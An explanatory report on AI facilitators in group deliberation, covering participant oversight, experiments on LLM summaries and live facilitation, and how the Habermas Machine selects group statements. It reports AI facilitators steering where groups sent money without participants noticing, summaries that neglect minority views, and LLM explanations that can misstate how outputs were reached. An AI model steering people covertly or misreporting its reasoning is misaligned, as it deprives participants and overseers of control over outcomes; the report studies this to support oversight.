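# Transparency and participant oversight in AI-facilitated deliberation

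## What does an AI facilitator do, and what would it mean to oversee it?

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons on a shared question before the group reaches a view or decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in some of these discussions by sharing out speaking time, prompting people who have said little, summarising the talk and drafting statements for the group to endorse. An *AI facilitator* is any AI system that shapes a group's deliberation in such ways. An *AI mediator* is an AI facilitator that writes *group statements*, texts meant to express the participants' shared position. Participant oversight means that participants can see what the system did, challenge it and, where necessary, overrule it.

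### Deliberation and the people who run it

In *AI and Deliberation*, Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025) describe deliberation as a respectful exchange of reasons among equals, with four norms: civility, equality, rationality and reciprocity. Civility means respecting other speakers, equality means giving everyone the same rights and a real chance to take part, rationality means giving reasons for claims, and reciprocity means replying to what others have said. Of the 171 articles they reviewed on AI in online discussion, 115 dealt with rationality, often with ways of mapping arguments, while few dealt with equality or reciprocity. They searched for articles in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the balance may have changed. Equality, though, is the norm most directly at stake when software decides who speaks next and whose points are kept in the record.

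The best-known setting is the citizens' assembly, for which organisers pick members of the public by lot so that the group broadly resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and work towards shared recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide. These forums are slow and expensive to run, which explains much of the interest in AI.

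Most deliberations depend on human facilitators. For *Facilitation in the AI Era*, Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 of these professionals on six continents for Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and found no agreed definition of facilitation. Some facilitators conduct the conversation, some referee it, and some see their task as "holding" the group while it works. They did agree that most of the job is designing the process before anyone enters the room, which means settling the purpose of the conversation and then choosing exercises to suit it. Once the conversation starts, some facilitators deliberately stop the group from deciding too quickly. They also rely on people's tendency to let old grievances drop, so the interviewees did not regard an AI system's perfect recall as a clear advantage.

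It is not always a mistake when a point disappears from a discussion. Traditions of facilitation also differ over what facilitation should achieve. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes some that aim for empowerment and mutual recognition, others that aim to retell the dispute in new terms, and others that aim to manage the parties' interests. A developer who automates facilitation has to choose among these aims or let the model's training determine the choice.

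### The jobs, and the choices inside them

Governments and civic groups already use AI to analyse citizens' input, moderate discussion and assist facilitators, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation. Most of the newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. According to the survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), LLMs can, among other tasks, warn about rule-breaking, suggest rewordings, monitor turns, write summaries and draft group statements. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) adds prompting quieter members and asking follow-up questions to draw out detail. Each of these tasks involves choices that participants may never notice.

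| Job | What the system does | Choices inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing turns | Tracks who has spoken and offers the floor | Whom to call on; whether a hesitant speaker gets more time |
| Prompting | Invites quiet members in and asks follow-up questions | Whose silence is a problem; which remark deserves a second question |
| Moderating | Warns about hostile or off-topic remarks, suggests other wording | Where anger becomes incivility; what belongs to the topic |
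| Summarising | Condenses the talk into themes | What to leave out; which views to merge |
| Drafting group statements | Proposes a text for the group to endorse | How to word a compromise; how much room a minority view gets |
| Pacing | Moves the group from one question to the next | When to step in; when to close a topic |

One system need not do all of this. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements from written opinions, and leaves speaking time and the flow of conversation to other systems or to people. The distinction matters for oversight because people can reread a draft statement and object to it, while a decision not to call on someone leaves no text to review.

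When to intervene is among a facilitator's least visible choices. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) compared how humans and LLMs make it. They showed ten trained social scientists and six open-source LLMs six-comment excerpts from real discussions, and asked whether a facilitator should encourage someone, rein someone in or stay out. Most of the human raters chose to stay out of most excerpts, while the models recommended intervening far more often, especially to encourage someone. In 36 cases, no human rater agreed with the models' majority view. One of the sharpest disagreements was over an excerpt in which speakers swapped stories about gender, schooling and work, and the human raters saw no need for a facilitator to intervene.

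In a further test, the models had to predict where a facilitator had spoken. One predicted an intervention at nearly every point, and another identified only about a tenth of the real ones. An organiser who chooses a model therefore also chooses how readily it intervenes, perhaps without knowing it. However, the raters were not professional facilitators, and six comments give far less context than a facilitator in the room would have. Stronger models were also available.

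Chwalisz and colleagues criticise AI moderators that enforce fixed speaking times regardless of emotion or communication style. They are also wary of summaries that organisers hand back to a group as "what you said", and prefer a first draft that a human facilitator checks and the group then revises together. Live studies reported in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* give this worry some support, because participants preferred LLM facilitators that were quietly steering outcomes. McKinney, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens' Assemblies*, names bias, false output, limited transparency and excessive machine influence as the main concerns.

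### Four properties that can come apart

People often use "transparency" for everything that might answer such concerns. Four separate properties are involved, and an invented case shows the difference.

Forty residents spend an evening discussing whether to close a shopping street to cars. One of them, Rosa, says she cannot walk far and would lose access to her pharmacy. An AI system produces a one-page summary that reports broad support for the closure and some worries about deliveries, but omits Rosa's objection.

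*Transparency* means that participants can find out that an AI is at work, what it did and under which rules. Suppose the organisers note on the page that a language model wrote the text from the transcript, with instructions to list the main points. Rosa now has transparency, but she still doesn't know why the model left out her point.

*Interpretability* means that participants can understand why the system produced a particular output or intervention. The organisers might explain that the software groups remarks into themes and drops any theme that fewer than three people raised. That answers Rosa's question, but if the page has already gone to the council and nobody takes comments, she can't use the explanation to get the page changed.

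*Contestability* means that participants can challenge what the system did and get a response that may change the result. For example, Rosa fills in a form, and a member of staff checks the transcript and puts the objection back in the summary. Rosa needs to see the summary to challenge it, but she doesn't need to know about the three-person rule, or even that software wrote the summary.

*Override* is the power to cancel or replace what the AI did, and its effect depends on who has it. If a majority of the forty can throw the summary out, the others may be content to keep it, and Rosa gets neither a reason nor an answer. If the human facilitator has the power, she might rewrite the summary overnight and restore the objection, and no participant would know that the AI had left it out.

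### When is transparency worth having?

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) gives a fuller account, drawn from research on civic AI, the systems that public bodies use for things like benefits and parking fines. It starts from an older distinction in the study of government. Transparency is nominal when an organisation merely releases information, and effective when the people concerned can understand and use it. If Rosa's organisers published the whole transcript and all of the model's instructions, most residents would get only nominal transparency.

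Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency *meaningful* when it meets three conditions. It has to relate to people's lived experience, covering something that matters to them in a form they can follow. It has to be actionable, opening some route to change. It also has to be feasible, given the technology, the law, the need for privacy and the money available. Whether transparency is meaningful depends on the audience. They give the example of freedom-of-information requests, which are opaque to many individual citizens but useful to organised groups that know how to file them and read the replies.

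The condition about production is hard for LLMs to meet. Murray-Rust and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to say precisely which inputs led a model to a particular word. Tessler and colleagues worry that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what an AI mediator writes, and they call for interpretability tools that keep checking the system against principles of fairness. Contestability partly avoids the problem, because people can dispute a decision without fully understanding how it was made. Murray-Rust and colleagues take this point from earlier work, along with a distinction between explanations, which are factual, and justifications, which defend a decision as right. "Fewer than three people raised it" explains the gap in Rosa's summary, but it doesn't justify using a headcount as the test for an objection about disabled access. Rosa could reasonably demand that the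 organisers defend that test.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also propose more direct controls, though the paper does not test them with users. A citizen might opt out of the algorithm and have a human officer handle the case, or tell the system that a fact is wrong and trigger a new assessment. These controls fit a benefits claim better than a deliberation, because a claimant can take her file to a human officer without affecting anyone else's. A group statement is one text for everybody, so Rosa cannot opt out of it alone, and any correction she gets changes what thirty-nine other people appear to have said.

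More disclosure can backfire too. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments in which extra information about a model made users worse at spotting its errors.

### Who could hold the power, and when?

A single participant is the best judge of whether a summary misstates her view, but she can't easily see a pattern across sessions, such as the system repeatedly dropping objections from older residents. Finding one takes records from many sessions and someone with the skill to compare them. In practice that means an outside auditor, who will usually arrive too late to repair the discussion in question. The group as a whole can say whether a statement reflects its position, but a vote gives little protection to a person whose view the majority would prefer to leave out. A human facilitator can step in at once, but may defer to the AI. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* warns that people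 may treat AI-produced structure as authoritative and settle on an interpretation too early.

Each of them can do different things before, during and after the discussion. Beforehand, participants can learn that an AI facilitator will be present, refuse it or help set its rules. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* says participants must know about the AI facilitator and should ideally consent to it, and advises keeping a human in charge of even highly autonomous systems. During the discussion, people can stop an intervention or correct a summary early enough to affect the rest of the conversation. Afterwards, they can reject a text, make a complaint or ask for an audit.

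Murray-Rust and colleagues lean towards real-time oversight, because an error keeps doing harm until it is corrected. The facilitators whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed were more divided. They wanted participants to be able to endorse or challenge AI summaries, and one asked for live notes on display "so they could correct it". But they also cautioned that a running overview of the conversation could bias reactions, steer the outcome or harden tensions, so a display meant for oversight could itself influence the deliberation.

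### The comparison with human facilitators

Participants already have some of these powers over a human facilitator. They can interrupt, ask why she moved on, or complain to the organisers in the break. Good facilitators invite correction by summarising what they have heard and asking whether they understood correctly. Participants don't need a technical interface for any of this, but they do need nerve, so informal oversight works best for confident people. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) cites social psychology research showing that people in a minority often go along in public while disagreeing in private.

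Human facilitators are not neutral either. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports an experiment with 107 students who were choosing the requirements for their own politics course. The students talked in groups of about five and then cast binding votes, unaware that they were in a study. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others, chosen at random, argued for one option. With neutral moderators, 17 percent of students chose a final paper plus one short paper over three short papers. When the moderator argued for the final paper, that share rose by about 20 percentage points. Arguing for the less popular exam format had an effect of similar size.

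These moderators pushed openly, so the experiment did not test the effect of subtler choices about speaking turns or wording. Still, evidence from outside the classroom suggests that the problem is real. Spada and Vreeland describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe where differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes. One of the two researchers also watched moderators of a participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

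A fair evaluation would therefore compare an AI facilitator with people like these and with the careful professionals Beacock and Saltz interviewed, rather than with perfect neutrality. Human facilitation is opaque too. Beacock and Saltz note that researchers still treat it as a "black box", and the ten raters in the timing study often disagreed, perhaps because they were paying attention to different parts of the same exchange.

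AI facilitators still have two disadvantages compared with human ones. First, participants can ask an AI facilitator why it intervened and get a fluent reply, but Tsirmpas and colleagues warn that the explanations LLMs give afterwards can misrepresent how they reached their output. Human facilitators rationalise too, but they have a reputation to lose and have to face the group the next morning. Second, an AI facilitator's bias can affect more people. A biased human facilitator influences only the tables she sits at, and colleagues with other leanings may offset her. If organisers run one model with the same instructions at every table, they would spread the same bias across the whole assembly. Mixing models might not help much, since Tsirmpas and colleagues found signs that the LLMs agreed with one another more than the people did.

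## How can an AI facilitator change a group's result without the group noticing?

An AI facilitator can leave people's points out of a summary. It can also steer a live discussion towards a particular decision, whether or not anyone designed it to. Researchers have measured both effects and found mostly small distortions, and in some experiments the facilitator helped. But participants' ratings of the discussion didn't show how the decision had been affected in any of the live experiments below.

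### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether LLMs neglect unusual views when they summarise many opinions. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States to write an opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question, on topics including tariffs, refugees and tipping. They then had 18 LLMs summarise the answers. Participants wrote alone, without discussion, so the study tests only the summarising step of deliberation.

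The main measure was *representativeness*, the degree to which a summary captures one person's opinion. To score it at this scale, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate human ratings. They recruited another 4,500 people for this. Each person wrote an opinion, read an LLM's summary of other people's opinions on the same question, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their own perspective. Each person also compared the summary with a second one. The small model learned from these answers to give a score between 0 and 1 for any combination of question, opinion and summary.

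Across all the qualities the model rated, its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the best general-purpose LLM, the correlation was only about 0.20. A correlation of 0.48 is too weak to trust the score of a single opinion. Averages over hundreds of opinions are more reliable, provided that the model doesn't systematically score unusual opinions lower.

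To identify minority opinions for the main analysis, the researchers used software that places texts with similar meanings close together, then picked out the opinions furthest from their neighbours. On yes-or-no questions, they did this separately for each side. A "minority opinion" here is therefore one with unusual reasoning, such as one participant's argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Its author may well be on the winning side, so the result doesn't show that summaries underrepresent the losing side of a vote.

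Averaged over all models and topics, these minority opinions scored 0.0364 lower on representativeness than the rest. The gap was 0.0011 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The researchers report that the minority gap is 34 times the random one, which is good evidence that it isn't an accident of sampling. But the ratio is a poor measure of how much people lose, because the gap for a random group should be close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a large result. One point on the five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125 on the model's scale, so the minority gap is about three-tenths of a rating point.

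That is a small loss for the average minority opinion, but the gap was similar across all 18 models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040, so an organiser could not have avoided it by choosing a different model. It is also about half the 0.072 difference in overall quality between the best and worst models.

For a second analysis, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most people in the country. On tariffs, summaries represented the self-described minority less well by up to 0.08, depending on the model. On the open question of how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

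A summary has limited room, so it is sometimes right to give less of it to a point that one person in 300 made. One of the opinions that the software flagged came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and no policymaker needs to hear about it. But Rosa's objection to the street closure could also be a rare remark. A representativeness score counts both omissions the same way, so someone still has to judge which ones matter.

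AI summaries can also omit points for reasons unrelated to how unusual they are. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five LLMs summarise debates in the European Parliament and checked how accurately the summaries represented each speaker. The models tended to drop speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented people who spoke in languages other than English less faithfully, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the bias against the middle of the debate, but the gaps between languages and parties persisted.

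The opinion study tested two models on up to 1,000 comments and found no such effect of order. Parliamentary speeches are usually longer than survey answers, which may explain the difference. A transcript of a citizens' assembly is probably more like the speeches. The Habermas Machine's developers reported that its revised statements took up dissenters' critiques, so neglect of minorities isn't inevitable either.

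### Steering a decision about money

People can compare a summary with what they remember writing, but steering in a live discussion is harder to identify. The clearest measurement comes from Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They asked groups of three to divide a budget among three charities after a five-minute text chat. The groups were dividing real money, $7,200 in total, and those that agreed more closely had more influence over where it went.

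The main experiment had 675 participants in 225 groups. Every group completed three rounds in random order, one with no facilitator and two with a facilitator running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the facilitator recapped the discussion. The other asked questions when it detected problems, such as people agreeing before anyone had given a reason. Both generated their messages live in the participants' chat.

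Neither version brought the groups significantly closer to agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after its first discussion. But the facilitators changed where some of the money went. When the Global Fund for Women was on the list, its share of the money was 5.5 percentage points lower with the question-asking facilitator than when the groups talked alone, and 3.8 points lower with the recapping one.

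Parisi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts and noticed that the facilitators often repeated the splits participants had proposed. If one person suggests an extreme division, a recap repeats the figure to the group, and people may start to bargain from it. Consistent with this, the shifts were larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups disagreed most. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It also leaves open why the same charity lost out under both facilitators. A version of the facilitator that recapped people's reasons but left out the numbers would be a good test.

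The shift itself calls for caution because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Nine charities and two facilitators make eighteen comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. The reported probability for the Global Fund for Women was below 0.1 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the 5.5-point figure is not settled until someone repeats the experiment. Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal welfare charity in a smaller experiment with 204 people. That comparison is weaker because the experiment compared three models and had no unfacilitated groups.

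Asked at the end which round they had preferred, participants in Parisi and colleagues' study favoured facilitated discussion by a clear margin. The people who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to choose the round without a facilitator. Many participants explained that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard, but the transcripts don't show more equal participation. Turns were about as unevenly spread with a facilitator as without one, and the three people together took an average of 14 turns with a facilitator, compared with 15 without.

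In the smaller experiment, Gemini wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 116. Participants still preferred Gemini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much and left people slightly more room to talk.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be too strong. A person can feel included because someone acknowledged her point, even if she spoke no more than before, and counting turns doesn't measure whether the others took the point up. Participants' ratings straight after each round also differed little between conditions. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three, and the score for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. The paper claims that people trusted the process more when the facilitators were steering, but none of the survey questions it lists is about trust.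 It is safer to conclude that the groups' allocation of money changed while their satisfaction stayed the same.

### Sharing more and deciding no better

Nobody can say whether the charity groups decided worse with a facilitator, because there is no correct way to divide a donation. Two other experiments used a task psychologists call a *hidden profile*, which does have a correct answer. The researchers split the facts among the members so that the best option was clear only if the group pooled them. In these tasks, groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, and often choose wrongly.

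In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's fact sheet made Myloria look best, but the full set of thirty facts, ten per city, favoured Eldoron by a wide margin. The experiment involved 1,475 people in 281 groups, and each group had ten minutes to talk by text. Groups had either no facilitator, an opening message urging them to share what they knew, an untrained human facilitator, or the LLM GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and replied when addressed.

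Groups with the LLM brought up 2.9 more of the thirty facts than groups with no facilitator, a moderate to large effect (0.61 standard deviations), and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. This may be because the LLM called on people more readily. On average, 68 percent of its messages in a discussion addressed a member directly, compared with 25 percent of the human facilitators' messages. At least part of the gain came from drawing in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing.

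| Condition | Every member added a new fact | The facts raised favoured the best city | The group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 39% of groups | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Unlike the charity experiment, this is good evidence that an AI facilitator can make participation more balanced. However, the extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron would have won a simple tally of the good and bad facts that members raised in 63 percent of the LLM's groups, but only 23 percent of the groups chose it. The LLM did little to change how members weighed the facts, and their choices followed the facts about Myloria more closely than those about the other cities, possibly because every member had arrived favouring it.

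The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement or moderate harm.

The participants' ratings did not reflect the better sharing or the poor decisions. People in all four conditions gave similarly high ratings to the discussion's productivity and their own influence. Between 77 and 80 percent would have repeated the task with the same group, although at least two-thirds of the groups in every condition had failed to choose the best city.

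Participants did notice how the facilitator behaved. They rated the LLM above the human facilitators for drawing out information and summarising, but also found it more distracting, and one complained of feeling "singled out" by it. Participants can apparently judge a facilitator's manner quite well, but they had no answer key for judging whether the facilitator helped them decide.

### When the facilitator did improve the decision

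*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In the study, 414 people in groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members could see four of them, and each member could also see two that the others could not. The correct candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional".

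The facilitator ran on GPT-5, a later model than the one in the city experiment, and had no access to the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue the other side when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. In a third of the groups, it posted to everyone. In another third, each member had their own facilitator, whose messages nobody else saw. The remaining groups had no facilitator.

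Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) reached the correct decision, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with either kind of facilitator. This is a substantial improvement, and there is no sign that the facilitators steered groups towards a wrong answer.

It is less clear how private facilitators helped groups decide more accurately. Groups without a facilitator mentioned on average 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 2.3 for groups with a shared facilitator. Only the difference between groups with no facilitator and groups with a shared one was statistically significant, so groups with private facilitators did not clearly share more of these facts.

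Some of the gain in correct decisions that Córdova and colleagues found could have come from winning over the last holdout in groups where two members already had the right answer. They counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and participants earned a bonus only if that happened. Both kinds of facilitator also made groups more likely to vote unanimously. Winning over the holdout was an improvement in this task because the holdout was wrong, but in a deliberation about values, where nobody can check who is right, the same push towards agreement might lead a minority to drop its dissent.

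Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect the improvement either. Those with and without a facilitator gave similar ratings for how well the discussion flowed, how well members pooled information and how much effort the task took. People with a shared facilitator rated it higher than people with private facilitators rated theirs on seven of eight questions about usefulness, even though groups with each type made the same number of correct decisions.

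Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator succeeded because it intervened only when that seemed useful and targeted known weaknesses in group discussion. That may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. In the city task, every member initially favoured the same wrong option, whereas in the hiring task each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so there was no shared mistake to correct. The hiring groups were also smaller. Testing both facilitators on the same task would show how much their design matters. Neither experiment included trained human facilitators, so we can't tell from them how the LLMs compare with professionals.

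### Why one participant can rarely tell

Everyone in the charity experiment could read every message the facilitator posted, but they had no practical way to discover the shift. It became visible only in a comparison across 225 groups, each of which had worked with and without a facilitator. Within a single group, five dollars more or less for one charity looks like ordinary compromise, and the members could not rerun the conversation without the facilitator to see what they would have decided.

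Omission is easier to spot, but only for the person it affects. Rosa can see that her pharmacy is missing from the summary, but not whether the system also dropped three other people's objections. To find out, she would have to read the whole transcript, which the summary is meant to spare her. Residents whose points were included have no particular reason to check. A score showing how well the summary covers each contribution could reveal some of these omissions.

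People may not know that their contribution is at risk. The opinion study compared the writers whom the software had flagged as unusual with those who believed their view differed from most people's. The two groups overlapped by less than 10 percent. The person with the kombucha, for example, was flagged but didn't believe their view was different. So people whose points a summary is likely to neglect will often assume that others have made the same point, and won't look for it in the summary.

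Organisers who rely on automatic quality checks can also miss the problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the usual measures compare the overall meaning of a summary with that of its source. A summary can report a speaker's opposition as support, or leave her out because someone else held a similar position, and still score well.

Participants also never see the interventions that the system considers but doesn't send. In the hiring experiment, one LLM read the chat when new messages arrived and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be. A message could go out only if the highest score was above 70. The participants saw neither the scores nor the rejected interventions. If such a system regularly gave a low score to prompting people who write hesitantly, participants could not tell from the chat.

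When a facilitator sends private messages, participants see even less of what it does. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member received different responses and wished everyone could see the same information. Their complaint makes sense for oversight, because if a facilitator urges one member to reconsider and tells another that the group is nearly agreed, neither can see the combined effect.

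However, people can sometimes sense that a result isn't theirs if someone asks them the right question. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 settled on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds of paired exchanges. The AI agents were ordinary members, not facilitators. Groups with 3 agents and groups with 18 converged about equally strongly, but those with 18 adopted the agents' wording, and words like "triangle" and "square" replaced "rabbit". The people in those groups agreed less with the final description. Each of those groups had only six humans, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that organisers would learn more by asking participants whether they agree with the text than whether they were satisfied with the discussion.

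## Which steps of the Habermas Machine can participants see and change?

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Participants write opinions, rank draft statements and criticise the winning one, so they can influence the result at several points. In between, the system writes many more drafts than it shows and votes on them on each participant's behalf, based on a prediction of how that person would vote. Participants don't see the discarded drafts or these votes.

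### From opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, participants had no part in choosing the question that began each session, such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?". Palomo Hernández (2025) explains in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that an LLM generated the questions from examples the developers had written, and the developers then removed any likely to provoke offensive replies.

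Each person first states how far they agree and writes an opinion of three to ten sentences, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong. They write privately and never talk to one another, an approach Tessler and colleagues call *caucus mediation*. It spares people the social pressure of a face-to-face discussion, but participants can compare the group statement only with their own opinion, because they haven't read anyone else's.

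The system then runs a simulated election. One LLM, the *generative model*, drafts candidate statements from the opinions; Tessler and colleagues give the example of 32 candidates. A second LLM, the *personalised reward model*, estimates how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. For five people and 32 candidates, it makes 160 estimates. The system converts these into a *predicted ranking* of the candidates for each person and combines the rankings using the Schulze method.

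The Schulze method compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate beats all the others, it wins. Sometimes none does, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then follows chains of victories from one candidate to another and rates each chain by its weakest victory. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. According to *Habermas Machine*, the developers chose this method because near-identical candidates don't distort the result and strategic voting has little effect on it. The first property is useful here because an LLM can easily write several versions of the same statement, and the developers blocked only exact duplicates.

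Participants then see and rank a small selection of statements, normally four. The system combines these real rankings by the same method and returns the winner to participants, who write critiques of it. It drafts revised candidates from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and again selects which ones to show. Participants rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner. One question takes about 15 minutes.

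| Step | What participants see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The question | Nothing |
| Writing opinions | Their own opinion | Their own opinion |
| Drafting candidates | Only the drafts selected for display | Nothing directly, though the drafts draw on their opinions |
| Predicting rankings | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Combining the predictions | Nothing | Nothing |
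| Ranking the displayed statements | Those statements | Their own ranking |
| Writing critiques | The winning statement | Their own critique |
| Revising | Only the revised drafts selected for display | Nothing directly, though the drafts draw on their critiques |
| Ranking the revised statements | Those statements | Their own ranking |
| Making the final choice | The first and revised winners | Their own choice between the two |

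Palomo Hernández counts only four occasions on which people intervene, two for writing and two for evaluating, and concludes that the design gives them a secondary role. The final choice is a fifth. All five give people real influence, but participants vote only on statements that have already won a hidden election based on predicted votes. When the developers tested each part of the system, they found that this election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

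Anyone can look up the Schulze method, and the developers have put the experiments' questions and data online. Participants in a session can't use any of this to find out how the system ranked the drafts on their behalf, so for them the transparency is only nominal.

Participants can also misread a statement they do see. *Habermas Machine* reproduces a session in which five people discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement mostly opposed it and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had proposed. A participant who had read only her own opinion could reasonably assume the idea came from someone else in the group.

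### How one wrong prediction changes the winner

Suppose five residents use the system to discuss closing a shopping street to cars. It drafts three statements. Statement A supports the closure with set hours for deliveries, B supports it with an exemption for disabled people, and C opposes it. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Participant | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Marta | A, B, C |
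| Neil | A, C, B |
| Omar | A, B, C |
| Priya | B, C, A |
| Quinn | B, A, C |

The model predicts that Marta, Neil and Omar prefer A to B. A therefore beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, and wins. But Omar's mother can't walk far, so he actually ranks them B, A, C. The model had no information about her because he wrote only about deliveries. With his real ranking, B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, and wins.

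If the system displays only A, Omar sees a statement he finds acceptable and has no reason to suspect a mistake. He can't find the error unless the system shows him the prediction. If he thinks of an exemption for disabled people himself, he could still ask for it in his critique, and the revised statement might include it. That would fix the result without anyone discovering the error.

If the system displays both A and B, participants correct the mistake when they vote. This is a good reason to show several statements, as in the 2024 experiments. Showing several doesn't help if the model wrongly ranks a draft far down a list of 32, because nobody will see that draft.

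A predicted ranking also hides how uncertain the model was. The developers trained the reward model on people's real rankings, using a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Each statement gets a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If Omar's predicted scores are 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, the probability that he prefers A is about 55 percent, but in the ranking this becomes a full vote for A. Even if the other four predictions are certain, A's win is only about 55 percent likely to be correct. Tessler and colleagues suggest carrying this uncertainty through to the count, so that a doubtful prediction has less effect than a confident one.

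This would help with random errors, but predictions may be consistently worse for some people. Tessler and colleagues warn that LLMs may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The system's training data came from 2,110 people in the UK, too few of them over 65. A small reward model trained on this data predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that the developers had only prompted. Newer models may do better, but an organiser who builds a similar system from an off-the-shelf chatbot should test its predictions on the people who will use it.

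Even if the predictions are perfect, someone has to choose how to combine them. Suppose Marta, Neil and Omar really do prefer A, and would each rate it 6 out of 7 and B 5 out of 7. Priya would give A 1 and B 7, and Quinn would give A 4 and B 7. A still wins the head-to-head contest by 3 to 2. But B has the higher average, at 5.8 against 4.6, and would also win under a rule that counts only the least satisfied person's rating, which is 5 for B and 1 for A.

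An earlier version of the system used these other kinds of rules. Tessler and colleagues now prefer rankings, partly because people can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings, and they call the combining rule a "transparent lever" that could give minorities more weight. The rule is transparent to whoever sets it, but the five residents would not know that a different rule would have produced a different statement.

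### What the 2024 experiments found

The developers published their main results in *Science* in 2024. In The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Palomo Hernández gives the sample as 5,734 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. The developers also repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones in 56 percent of cases. This is a modest advantage, since equal popularity would have given 50 percent. The human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with professionals. Participants judged the AI's statements to be clearer and better at presenting the majority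 position, but not significantly different in how well they included the minority position.

Groups were less divided after the procedure than before it, but the experiments give two reasons to doubt that the AI persuaded them. Groups also moved towards the majority view when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* suggests that the caucus procedure may have caused the shift. When participants shared their opinions without a mediator, there was no significant shift. The developers also found no statistical relationship between bias in the AI's statements and how people changed their minds. This is reassuring about steering, although the null result is only as reliable as the measure of bias.

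In surveys afterwards, participants usually said they had influenced the final outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The answers on pressure are informative, since people can usually tell when someone is pushing them openly. The answers on influence are harder to interpret. Participants had some reason to feel influential, since they saw a new statement appear after their critiques, but they couldn't judge whether the system had predicted their votes correctly. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method.

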